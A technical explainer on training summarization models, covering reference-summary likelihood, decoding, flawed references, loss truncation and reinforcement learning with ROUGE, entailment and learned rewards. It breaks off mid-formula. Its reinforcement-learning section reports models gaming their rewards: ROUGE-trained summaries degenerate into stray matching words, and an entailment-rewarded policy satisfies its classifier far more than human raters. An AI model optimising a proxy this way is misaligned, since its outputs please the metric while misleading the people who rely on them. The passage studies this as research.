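# The Likelihood of Human-Written Reference Summaries as a Training Signal

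## Reference summaries and the probability a model gives them

Automatic summarization is the task of turning a document into a shorter text that keeps its main information. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have mostly trained neural language models to do this using documents that people have already summarized. They adjust the model until it gives those summaries a high probability. A reference summary is a human-written summary stored in a dataset as the target for a particular document. Its likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to it given the document. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on training summarization models, describes maximizing this likelihood as the standard training algorithm for the task.

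### Where the references come from

Paying people to write hundreds of thousands of summaries is expensive, so researchers look for summaries that people have already written for other purposes, such as those on news websites. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected about 93,000 articles from CNN's website and 220,000 from the Daily Mail's. Both publishers add a few bullet points to an article to give its main facts. To make a reading test for machines, Hermann and colleagues turned each bullet into fill-in-the-blank questions by removing one name at a time.

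A year later, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues put the names back and restored each article's bullets to their original order, treating them as a summary of several sentences, in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016). The result is the CNN/DailyMail dataset. Their version has 286,817 training pairs, with articles averaging 766 words and summaries averaging 53. The version most people now use goes back to *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017). Its summaries average 56 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it has 287,226 training pairs, though counts in other papers differ by a few hundred.

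The other main source is Reddit, a discussion site where people who write a long post often add a summary that begins "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The same person therefore writes both the document and its reference. The raw TL;DR dataset has about 3 million posts, many of them unusable. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues cleaned the data in two stages. They first removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, along with comments, posts over 512 tokens, posts on subjects such as suicide, and everything from forums that an ordinary reader would struggle to follow. That left 287,790 posts. They then kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, mainly so that differences in length would not distort later comparisons of quality. The final dataset has 123,169 posts with their references, of which they held out about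 5% for validation. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships.

In one post, a 20-year-old man who has met a girl at a festival asks for tips for a date the next day. His own summary opens "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", and then asks what to bring and what to do. Any post can be summarized in many ways, and some writers summarize badly, but the dataset holds only one summary per post and training treats it as the right answer.

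### From tokens to the likelihood of a text

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which mostly match whole words in English, while the German *Energieinhalt* ("energy content") splits into three. Given a context, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's toy example, which has a four-word vocabulary, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

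A model that can do this for one token can also give a probability to a whole text, by the chain rule. Write x for the document and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of a summary. Then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, … yₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token given the document and the part of the summary that comes before it. Suppose that the reference for the beach post were just "going to the beach", and that a model gave its four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4.

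| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm | Likelihood of the text so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| going | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| to | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.1 |
| the | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.08 |
| beach | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.032 |

The likelihood of the reference is 0.032. Products like this soon become too small to work with easily, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-likelihood here is −3.44 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

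The likelihood in the last column can never rise, because each new token multiplies it by a number no greater than one. If the summary had a fifth token and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the likelihood would still fall, to 0.029. For texts of realistic length, the likelihood becomes tiny. If the model predicted the tokens of every summary about as well as it predicts these, a 24-token reference would have a likelihood of about one in a billion and a 48-token reference about one in a billion billion, even if the longer summary were just as good.

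Comparing texts of different lengths therefore requires a per-token measure. The average log-probability in the example is −3.44 divided by four, or −0.86. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average, which here is e^0.86, or 2.36. Roughly, the model is as uncertain at each step as if it had to pick from 2.36 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the minimum is 1, which a model would reach if it gave every token a probability of 1. Adding the fifth token improves perplexity to 2.03 even though it lowers the likelihood. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so perplexities are comparable only between models that split it the same way.

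### Training a model on references

A modern language model learns to predict text in at least two rounds. The first is pretraining on a large body of general writing, which for Stiennon and colleagues' models was 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the same kind of training on example outputs for a task, here reference summaries. The model receives a post's forum, title and text, followed by "TL;DR:", and learns to continue with what the post's author wrote. The references in the filtered TL;DR dataset total fewer than six million tokens, so most of the model's command of English must come from pretraining. See and colleagues worked before pretraining was usual in this field, and their network learned even its representations of single words from the news dataset alone. General-purpose assistants also get their summarizing skill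 partly from fine-tuning, and Jurafsky and Martin list summaries among the tasks in its example instructions.

In both rounds the quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is the negative log-likelihood of the target text. With y\* for the reference, it is

loss = −[log p(y\*₁ | x) + log p(y\*₂ | x, y\*₁) + … + log p(y\*ₙ | x, y\*₁, … y\*ₙ₋₁)]

For "going to the beach", the sum is 3.44. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) uses this sum, while See and colleagues divide it by the number of tokens, which would give 0.86. Training then changes the model's parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of examples.

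Every factor in the formula depends on earlier tokens of the reference, not on what the model itself would have written. After "going", the model in the example gives "to" a probability of only 0.2, and it may well give "on" a higher one. Either way, training adds 1.61 to the loss for the low probability of "to", puts "to" into the context, and moves on to the next token. This procedure is called teacher forcing, and Paulus and colleagues credit it to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. It makes training simple, since the model never has to generate a summary and nobody has to grade one. When the model later summarizes a new document, it has no reference and must continue from its own earlier words.

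### Decoding and scoring a summary

Training produces probabilities, and a user wants a text. Decoding is the rule that gets from one to the other.

The simplest rule is greedy choice, which takes the most probable token at every step. After "So long and thanks for", it always produces "all". Sampling instead draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, which in this textbook example are 0.44 for "all" and 0.08 for "that". A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities by dividing the model's raw scores before they are converted, and a low value exaggerates the differences between the scores. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 10 flattens the distribution until all four words in the example have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling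 becomes greedy choice. Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of zero for their final human evaluations.

Greedy choice may not find the most probable text. Suppose a model gives "Going" a probability of 0.6 and "First" 0.4 as the opening of a summary, but the best word after "Going" has a probability of 0.3, while "date" after "First" has 0.9. Greedy choice picks "Going" and produces a two-word text with a probability of 0.18, while "First date" has 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by extending several partial texts at each step and keeping the few with the highest total probability. Nallapati and colleagues kept five, and See and colleagues kept four. Beam search still only approximates the mode, the single most probable output. With the 50,000-word vocabulary that See and colleagues used, there are more than 10^225 possible texts of 48 words, too many for any computer to check.

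To score a finished summary automatically, researchers usually use ROUGE, which Paulus and colleagues describe as a measure of the overlap in n-grams (short runs of words) between a generated summary and a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

### Three quantities called "likelihood"

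"Likelihood" can refer to several different numbers when a model can both score a human text and write its own, and arguments about whether likelihood is a good training signal often confuse them. In the table, x is the document and y\* is the reference, as before. y is a summary that the model generated, and z is text that it writes before the reference, such as its reasoning.

| Quantity | Whose text gets the probability | Use |
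| --- | --- | --- |
| log p(y\* given x) | A person's | Loss: training raises it directly |
| log p(y\* given x and z) | A person's, after text by the model | Reward for z |
| log p(y given x) | The model's own | Supposed sign that y is good |

The training formula above uses the likelihood of the reference summary as a loss. The model can compute this loss without generating any text, and everything it learns from the loss comes from a summary that a person wrote.

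When the likelihood of the reference is the reward, the model has to write something first. Suppose it drafts a few notes on the beach post, and with those notes in its context the likelihood of "going to the beach" rises from 0.032 to 0.1. This raises the log-likelihood from −3.44 to −2.30, a gain of 1.14 nats. Training credits the notes with this gain and makes notes of that kind more probable. The reference serves only to measure how useful the notes were, and the model's ability to predict it without notes need not change.

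The likelihood of the model's own output involves no human text. It is the probability the model assigns to a summary it generated, and a high value counts in the summary's favor. Beam search uses this likelihood implicitly whenever it keeps one partial text and drops another. Liu and colleagues use it explicitly to rank candidate summaries. Their score is the sum of the log-probabilities of a candidate's tokens, divided by the candidate's length raised to a power α. Setting α to 0 gives the plain log-likelihood, which favors short texts for the reason in the worked example, and setting it to 1 gives the average per token. Stiennon and colleagues test how often the summary with the higher log-probability in a pair is the one people prefer. They compare log-probability with other measures such as ROUGE, length and a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons to predict such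 preferences.

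## What maximizing the likelihood of references teaches a model

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss on references by shifting probability from some tokens to others. A simple rule determines these shifts, and therefore what a model learns from references, including bad ones.

### The effect of one token

Before a model gives probabilities, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Write s_v for the score of token v and p_v for its probability. The gradient tells training how fast the log-probability of the reference token changes as each score changes:

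slope with respect to s_v = 1 − p_v if v is the reference token, and −p_v if it is not

Training raises the score of the reference token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. In the textbook example with four words, suppose the reference continues "So long and thanks for" with "your".

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
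| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.30 |
| the | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| your | 0.15 | +0.85 | 0.37 |
| that | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

Real training takes much smaller steps and moves the scores indirectly, through parameters that all contexts share, but the proportions still hold. A reference token that already has a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01, so most of the learning comes from tokens to which the model gave a low probability. These include names, numbers and any detail the document does not contain.

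If the same context comes up many times and a fraction q_v of human writers continue with token v, the average push on the score of v is q_v − p_v. This push is zero for every token only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of human choices, so training settles there.

### Matching the human distribution

The same holds for whole summaries. Imagine that a great many people summarize document x, and let h(y | x) be the share of them who write summary y. People do differ here: *References Matter* (2025), a study of how the choice of references affects evaluation, finds that different people's summaries of one text vary more than different language models' summaries do. The model's average loss over these writers is

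average loss = −Σ h(y | x) log p(y | x)

where the sum runs over all possible summaries. Adding and subtracting Σ h(y | x) log h(y | x) splits this into two parts:

average loss = Σ h(y | x) log [h(y | x) / p(y | x)] − Σ h(y | x) log h(y | x)

The first part of the loss is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model, which measures how far apart the two are. The second is the entropy of the human distribution, which reflects how much people vary and which training cannot change. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) points out that lowering the loss therefore means lowering the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best possible model by this measure writes each summary exactly as often as the whole population of writers does, rather than imitating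 only the best writers.

No real model learns h exactly, because that would require unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent h. TL;DR and CNN/DailyMail have only one reference per document, so the model has to estimate what people would write about the beach post from thousands of similar posts. As a result, it can apply a habit common in the dataset to a document where the habit makes no sense.

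### Why researchers use it

There are strong practical reasons to use this loss. A current language model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a reference in one run of the network, called a forward pass. A 40-token reference provides 40 corrections, whereas a rating of the whole summary would provide one number. Training also doesn't require sampling summaries from the model or judging them, and since pretraining uses the same loss, fine-tuning takes little more than a new dataset and a lower learning rate. Stiennon and colleagues trained on their TL;DR references once, in batches of 128, which comes to about 900 updates.

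A low KL divergence also limits how well any judge could tell a model's summaries from human ones. Kang and Hashimoto measure this with the total variation distance, which is 0 if the best possible judge can only guess and 1 if the judge is always right. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of this distance is at most half the KL divergence. If the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, the distance is at most 0.1, and the judge is right at most 55% of the time. But at 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the judge's accuracy, and a gap of 0.05 nats per token over a 40-token summary is enough to get there.

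The loss also has no upper limit. It is 2.3 nats when the model gives a human summary a probability of one in ten, 13.8 nats at one in a million, and infinite at zero. A model that learned one safe summary and gave little probability to the other ways people write would have a very high loss, so training preserves variety. Unfortunately, the loss for giving a human summary low probability is just as high when that summary is wrong.

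### Three summaries of one post

Suppose that half of all writers would summarize the beach post with A, which is faithful. Another 20% would write B, a faithful paraphrase of A. The other 30% would write C, which adds a plan for a picnic that the post never mentions. The table compares the optimum with two models that each assign a probability of only 1% to one of the summaries and divide the rest between the other two in the human proportions.

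| | Human writers | Best model by likelihood | Model that avoids C | Model that avoids B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, faithful | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| B, faithful paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| C, invents a picnic | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Average loss in nats | | 1.03 | 1.81 | 1.46 |

The model that almost never invents anything has the worst loss of the three. If it assigned C zero probability, its loss would be infinite.

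This example explains two complaints that Stiennon and colleagues make about likelihood training. The first is that it does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms. If a writer's reference is A, a model that splits its probability evenly between A and B has a loss of 0.69 nats on that reference, and so does one that splits it evenly between A and C. The same is true of single tokens. If a model gives "beach" a probability of 0.4, its loss on that token is 0.92, whether the remaining 0.6 goes to "seaside" or to "mountains". Averaged over many writers, the loss does depend on whether the model favors B or C, but only because one is more common than the other. In the table, avoiding the false summary raises the loss more than avoiding the harmless one because more people write the false one.

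They also object that the model has an incentive to put probability on every human summary, including the poor ones. That is the 0.30 for C at the optimum. (A further complaint, about errors that build up when a model continues its own text, has less to do with the references.)

A model with this distribution can still write good summaries. If it always outputs its most probable summary, it writes A every time and is better than the average human writer in the example. Something like this happened when Stiennon and colleagues' labelers rated summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. Summaries from T5, a Google model fine-tuned on the references, scored 5.92 out of 7, while the references scored 5.54 and were almost exactly as long. Choosing probable text removes errors that are rare or scattered, but not errors that most writers make, so the quality of the model's summaries depends heavily on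 which errors the references contain and how often.

### How bad the references are

On CNN/DailyMail, Stiennon and colleagues' labelers rated the first three sentences of an article higher than its reference summary, with average scores of 6.23 and 5.54. Part of the difference is due to length, since the three sentences are about 50% longer and cover more. After a statistical adjustment to equal length, they still score 5.68.

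The researchers then reread the 20 of 143 comparisons in which the reference had lost by three points or more. Thirteen of the 20 references omitted a key point, and 10 added information that was not in the article, so at least three did both. This happened because editors often wrote these bullet points for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out.

XSum has a more serious version of the same problem. It contains 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary, which is the journalist's own introductory sentence. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), three trained annotators marked every unsupported stretch of text in the references for 500 articles. All three agreed on at least one unsupported word in 76.9% of the references. Of the 500 references, 73.1% added information from outside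 the article, such as the year of a London mayoral election, while only 7.4% misrepresented something in the article.

These figures measure how often a model must produce information it cannot get from the article. They do not show that BBC journalists make things up, because Maynez and colleagues presumed that the references were true and did not check them. The four models they tested, all trained on XSum, added unsupported material in 73% to 79% of summaries, almost the same rate as the journalists. For the best of the four, about nine in ten of the unsupported summaries failed a check against outside sources. The models had learned to add background about as often as journalists do, without having the journalists' knowledge.

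*Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains how likelihood leads to such guesses, using XSum articles about football clubs signing players. All 43 references in a sample give the player's full name and 88% give his position, even when the article mentions neither. One reference reports that Cheltenham Town have signed the striker Brian Graham on a free transfer. The article does not mention his first name, his position or that the transfer was free. The summary from BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned on XSum, calls him "midfielder Scott Graham" and describes the move as a loan until the end of the season.

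Under simplifying assumptions, King and colleagues show that a model choosing the most probable summary will state a detail whenever its best guess is more probable than leaving the detail out. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.88 to naming a position and, when a position is named, 0.35 to "midfielder". Then "midfielder" has a probability of 0.88 × 0.35, or 0.31, while leaving the position out has only 0.12. The model writes "midfielder" even though, by its own probabilities, this will be wrong about two times in three. Choosing the most probable summary doesn't prevent the guess here because summaries name a position so often.

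The references look even worse when compared with summaries from language models that had not been fine-tuned on these datasets. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to rate summaries of 100 articles from each dataset. The table gives the share of summaries that the workers judged faithful to the article. Pegasus is a model fine-tuned on the references, and Instruct Davinci is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

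| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| References | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Pegasus | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Instruct Davinci, five references in its prompt | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 0.99 | 0.97 |

On XSum, showing Instruct Davinci five references, without any training, lowered its faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.77. Its coherence score rose from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5, so the examples led it to write more coherently but also to add unsupported details. Pegasus, which was trained on some 200,000 such references, was faithful only 57% of the time.

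Later audits find similar defects in other collections. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) reports that the references in XL-Sum, another dataset scraped from the web, score about 0.23 lower than a set of better human summaries on two automatic consistency tests scored from 0 to 1. The paper asks whether such references are "impossible examples that effectively encourage hallucination".

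In the widest recent audit, *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model, with human checks, to list the key facts in each of 1,800 conversations from 13 datasets. Another model then checked the references against the conversations. The references contained 39.1% of the key facts, and the conversations supported 81.6% of the claims in them. Summaries by GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest of the 28 models tested, contained 42.6% of the key facts, and 93.4% of their claims were supported.

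Length partly explains the figure for key facts. References for media interviews average under 50 tokens, while stating the key facts of an interview takes about 265, and the models had no length limit. References for medical consultations are longer, averaging about 160 to 550 tokens depending on the dataset, and contain 81.8% of the key facts. Length does not as easily explain why the references make more unsupported claims.

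But that test counts true background knowledge as unsupported, and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) shows that this matters. It studies five other datasets, including editors' synopses of Chinese web novels, official summaries of EU laws, and news articles that explain scientific papers. On the science articles, human references scored below the average of five leading models when the source was the only evidence allowed, but scored higher when the checkers could use outside knowledge. Human readers also ranked the references above the models' summaries 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. The references were more informative and more faithful, although the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more coherent.

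So whether a human reference is a good training target depends on what it was written to do. An editor's condensation of a novel for people who have not read it is a good target, but a bullet point written to go under a headline may be a poor one even if it is good journalism.

### Filtering

The obvious remedy is to remove bad references before training. In the example, deleting every C leaves A and B in a ratio of five to two, so the optimal model assigns 71% probability to A and 29% to B. This leaves the loss function unchanged but gives the model better references to imitate.

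Crude filters can improve a set of references. Stiennon and colleagues limited the length of TL;DR references, which also removed many poor ones, since those under 16 tokens were usually of low quality. Their reward model later scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 nats worse on average, which means the odds of a person preferring them were about 1.6 times lower. The limit must have removed some good short summaries too.

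Filtering summaries more strictly requires a way to judge them. *SLiC-HF* (2023), a paper on learning from human comparisons, starts with a model fine-tuned on the TL;DR references and trains it further on selected summaries, still by maximizing likelihood. It then uses a separate ranking model, trained on human preferences, to measure how often the resulting model's summaries beat the references.

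| Further fine-tuning | Wins against references |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45.0% |
| On summaries that people preferred in earlier comparisons | 51.7% |
| On the best of eight summaries by the model itself | 65.4% |

The last figure probably overstates the method's benefit, because the same ranking model picked the training summaries and scored the outcome. In a human evaluation on 100 posts, further fine-tuning raised average quality only from 3.10 to 3.32, and the references scored 3.17. The best-of-eight version also trains on the model's own samples, chosen by a judge, instead of human text, so it cannot teach the model anything that none of the eight samples contains.

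Filtering works poorly when most references contain unsupported content. If researchers removed unsupported references from XSum at the rate Maynez and colleagues found, about 47,000 of 204,045 training examples would remain. They would also need a reliable way to identify those references, and a checker that looks only at the source would remove references with accurate background information as well as those with invented details. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) replaces the references with summaries that language models wrote for CNN/DailyMail, XSum and a dialogue dataset, and uses GPT-4o to mark the spans that the source does not support.

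### Commissioning new references

Researchers can also pay for better summaries. Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers to summarize 100 of the news articles in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. Crowd workers judged 93% of a sample of these summaries faithful, compared with 64% of the original references, and rated them about 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale for both coherence and relevance.

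Each summary took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $4. At that rate, replacing the 123,169 references in TL;DR would cost about $490,000 and take between 25,000 and 31,000 hours. Stiennon and colleagues considered a smaller version, in which labelers would spend about as much time writing new summaries as they had spent giving feedback, and a model would be fine-tuned on the results. That would have allowed a fair comparison with human feedback, but they decided it was too expensive, so their experiments don't show how well a model could do with good references alone. Zhang and colleagues did not train on their new summaries either, though they suspect that fine-tuned models would do much better with such data.

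The writers also have to be better than the model. Annotators liked summaries by Zhang and colleagues' freelancers and by Instruct Davinci, a model from 2022, equally on average. Experts have a better chance. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists' summaries beat those by language models by a small margin, and Anthropic's Sonnet came close. Time may matter as much as expertise. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues collected 120 new summaries from ordinary crowd workers, who had up to two hours for each. On all five datasets, these summaries beat the models' in informativeness and faithfulness by more than the original references did.

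Even a model that perfectly imitates excellent references may not write the summaries people prefer, because people do not always write what they like to read. One of Zhang and colleagues' freelancers wrote summaries mostly in their own words but later, in the blind comparison, preferred Instruct Davinci's summaries 57% of the time, although those summaries copied far more from the article.

### Loss truncation

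Kang and Hashimoto's method ignores the references to which the model assigns the lowest likelihood, on the theory that these are often bad. It doesn't need a judge or new references.

One test of the theory used Gigaword, a dataset for generating headlines from news articles. Of the 300 headlines examined, 35% contained facts that were not in the text. For example, one says that Microsoft's new software becomes available on Thursday, but the text gives no day. Headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest, and more than 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 contained new facts. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) reports a related pattern in the XSum references that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. BART's uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy, averaged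 3.12 at the start of invented passages and 2.39 at supported tokens.

Loss truncation works in three steps:

1. Train on all references in the ordinary way for a while. Early losses mean little, and even a bad reference teaches the model some English.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the threshold above which the worst fraction c of them lie.
3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for any reference above the threshold.

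On Gigaword, the researchers set c to 0.6, so that after the first step the model learned only from the 40% of headlines it predicted best. In human evaluations, this raised a quality score for randomly sampled headlines from 0.58 to 0.70 but lowered a diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88. They then combined truncation with a decoding rule that samples many headlines and outputs one from the most probable tenth. When crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline was in the article, the average was 3.79 for this combination, 3.63 for the human headlines, and 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search. The combination's diversity score was only 0.12, but beam search's was also low, at 0.18.

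Kang and Hashimoto prove a version of Pinsker's inequality for truncated data, in which the square of the total variation distance between the model and the full set of references is at most half the KL divergence on the references that remain, plus 2c + c². This is useful for small c, because the bound stays finite even if the model gives a few references zero probability. But at c = 0.6, 2c + c² is already 1.56, so any model satisfies the bound, because the distance never exceeds 1. The theorem therefore does not explain the good results on Gigaword, which are an empirical finding.

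Truncation depends on bad references being improbable, but in the beach post example C, which invents a picnic, is more probable than B, the faithful paraphrase. At the optimum, the model's loss is 0.69 on A, 1.61 on B and 1.20 on C, so dropping the worst 20% removes B. The model then learns to write A 62.5% of the time and C 37.5%, and it invents the picnic more often than before. Truncation would work if the writers of C had each made up something different. With ten different inventions at 3% each, every invention would have a loss of 3.5 and be dropped before A or B. A wrong weekday in a headline is that kind of error. The "midfielder" habit in XSum is closer to the picnic, since much of what the references add follows a pattern that the model can predict.

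Truncation has other drawbacks. A loss summed over tokens grows with length, so truncation may drop long references even if they are accurate. It may also drop accurate references for unusual documents. Truncation either keeps a reference or drops it, whereas methods derived from policy gradients give references graded weights.

Truncation also cannot find omissions, because a fact that a reference leaves out has no tokens and adds nothing to the loss. If anything, the shorter text is more likely. Of the 20 CNN/DailyMail references that did so much worse than the opening of the article, 13 had left out a key point, and that omission would not push their loss over the threshold.

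## Rewards computed on sampled summaries

Likelihood training cannot correct what a reference leaves out, but a reader who compares a finished summary with the document can see what is missing and give the summary a low mark. Reinforcement learning can train a model on such marks. One training step works like this:

1. The model reads a document x and samples a summary y.
2. A judge, usually another program, gives the summary a number r(x, y), the reward.
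3. Training raises the probability of y if the reward was better than expected, and lowers it if the reward was worse.

### The policy gradient

Researchers call a model trained this way a policy. The goal is the highest average reward over the summaries that the policy itself writes:

J = Σ p(y | x) r(x, y)

The sum runs over all possible summaries, which are far too many to list, so training has to estimate the gradient of J from samples. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The parameters affect p but not r, and since ∇ log p equals ∇p divided by p, ∇p equals p ∇ log p. Therefore

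∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x) r(x, y) ∇ log p(y | x)

The last expression is an average over the policy's own summaries, so we can estimate it without bias from a single sampled summary by multiplying the summary's reward by the gradient of its log-probability. This is the policy gradient, also known as the score-function estimator or REINFORCE, after an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992. It doesn't require the derivative of r, so we can use a reward even if it has no derivative, such as a count of shared words or a person's grade.

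The estimate is noisy, and a baseline b makes it less so. Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so Σ p ∇ log p = Σ ∇p = 0. Subtracting the same number b from every reward therefore leaves the average unchanged:

∇J = Σ p(y | x) [r(x, y) − b] ∇ log p(y | x)

In the beach post example, a policy that matches the human writers exactly gives probability 0.50 to A, 0.20 to the paraphrase B and 0.30 to C, which invents a picnic. A judge gives A and B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.7. If each summary is treated as a single choice with its own raw score, the average push on a score is the summary's probability times the difference between its reward and 0.7, which is +0.15 for A, +0.06 for B and −0.21 for C. Under likelihood training, the average push on every score would be zero, because the policy already matches the writers.

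Without a baseline, sampling C changes nothing because its reward is 0, so C loses probability only when the policy samples A or B. With b = 0.7, every sample of C lowers C's probability. The baseline also reduces the variance of a one-sample update, summed over the three scores, from 0.32 to 0.08.

### How this differs from likelihood training

Both methods follow the gradient of a log-probability. In likelihood training the text is a reference and its weight is always 1.

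| | Likelihood of references | Reward on samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the text | A person | The model |
| Where the signal falls | On each token separately | Usually on the whole summary, as one number |
| Source of noise | Which reference the dataset holds | Which summary the model samples, and errors in the reward |
| Cost of a step | One pass over a stored text | Writing a summary token by token, then scoring it |
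| Bad outputs | Lose probability only as others gain it | Lose probability when the model writes them |

A single reward for the whole summary doesn't identify which words were wrong. If a 40-token summary contains one false word, a low reward lowers the probability of all 40 tokens, and the 39 good ones recover only over many samples. The policy also learns nothing about summaries it never generates. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, point out that a policy can get stuck generating gibberish that always earns zero reward, so researchers start with a model already trained on references.

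The method also takes a lot of compute and labor. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy, which wrote a million summaries during training, and thousands of hours of labelers' time to build the reward. However, a document doesn't need a reference summary for this kind of training, so the team could use posts whose own summaries they had rejected as too short or too long.

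### ROUGE as the reward

For Paulus and colleagues, the reward was ROUGE-L, the overlap measure used to evaluate summaries. They started from a network trained on CNN/DailyMail references. At each step it produced two summaries of an article, a sampled one yˢ and a greedy one ŷ, whose score served as the baseline:

loss = [r(ŷ) − r(yˢ)] × log p(yˢ | x)

If the sampled summary scores higher than the greedy one, the bracketed term is negative, so lowering the loss makes the sampled summary more probable. The paper also trained a version on a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary likelihood loss. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

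| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward raised ROUGE scores, but readers disliked the resulting summaries. In one example, about the racing driver Jenson Button, the summary with the best ROUGE-1 score of the three ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." Stray words can match the reference without forming a sentence. The likelihood loss penalizes such fragments because people almost never write them, which is probably why the version trained on both losses reads best. That version gives the ROUGE loss a weight of 0.9984 and the likelihood loss 0.0016, but this mostly compensates for a difference in the size of the two losses. With a ROUGE-2 reward, the summaries almost always ran to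 the maximum length and often broke off in mid-sentence.

ROUGE also depends on the reference, including its faults. If the dataset's reference for the beach post happens to be C, a summary gets a higher reward for mentioning a picnic.

A reward can avoid this by comparing the summary with the document instead. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. The reward combined the classifier's log-probability that the article implies the summary with a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. Three people checked each summary of 100 XSum articles.

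| Summaries | Supported by the article | Covers the main points | ROUGE-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| References | 23.6% | 62.6% | |
| Fine-tuned on all references | 27.3% | 61.6% | 45.32 |
| Fine-tuned on references the classifier accepts | 31.3% | 61.3% | 43.84 |
| Entailment reward, weak penalty | 56.6% | 78.0% | 41.77 |

The same classifier improved the summaries far more as a reward than as a filter. The reward acts on the mistakes that this particular model makes, while a filter can only remove bad examples. ROUGE fell as the summaries improved, as one would expect when three quarters of the references contain unsupported material. Part of the gain may come from brevity, since the rewarded summaries are about four tokens shorter and so make fewer claims. The classifier accepted 95% of them, while human raters accepted 57%, so the policy had learned to meet the classifier's standard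 better than the raters'.

### A reward learned from comparisons

Faithfulness is only one part of quality, and nobody has a formula for the whole. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict which of two summaries people would choose. They collected 64,832 comparisons, took a model fine-tuned on the TL;DR references, and added an output layer that produces a single number. If people preferred summary y₁ to y₂, the loss is

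loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

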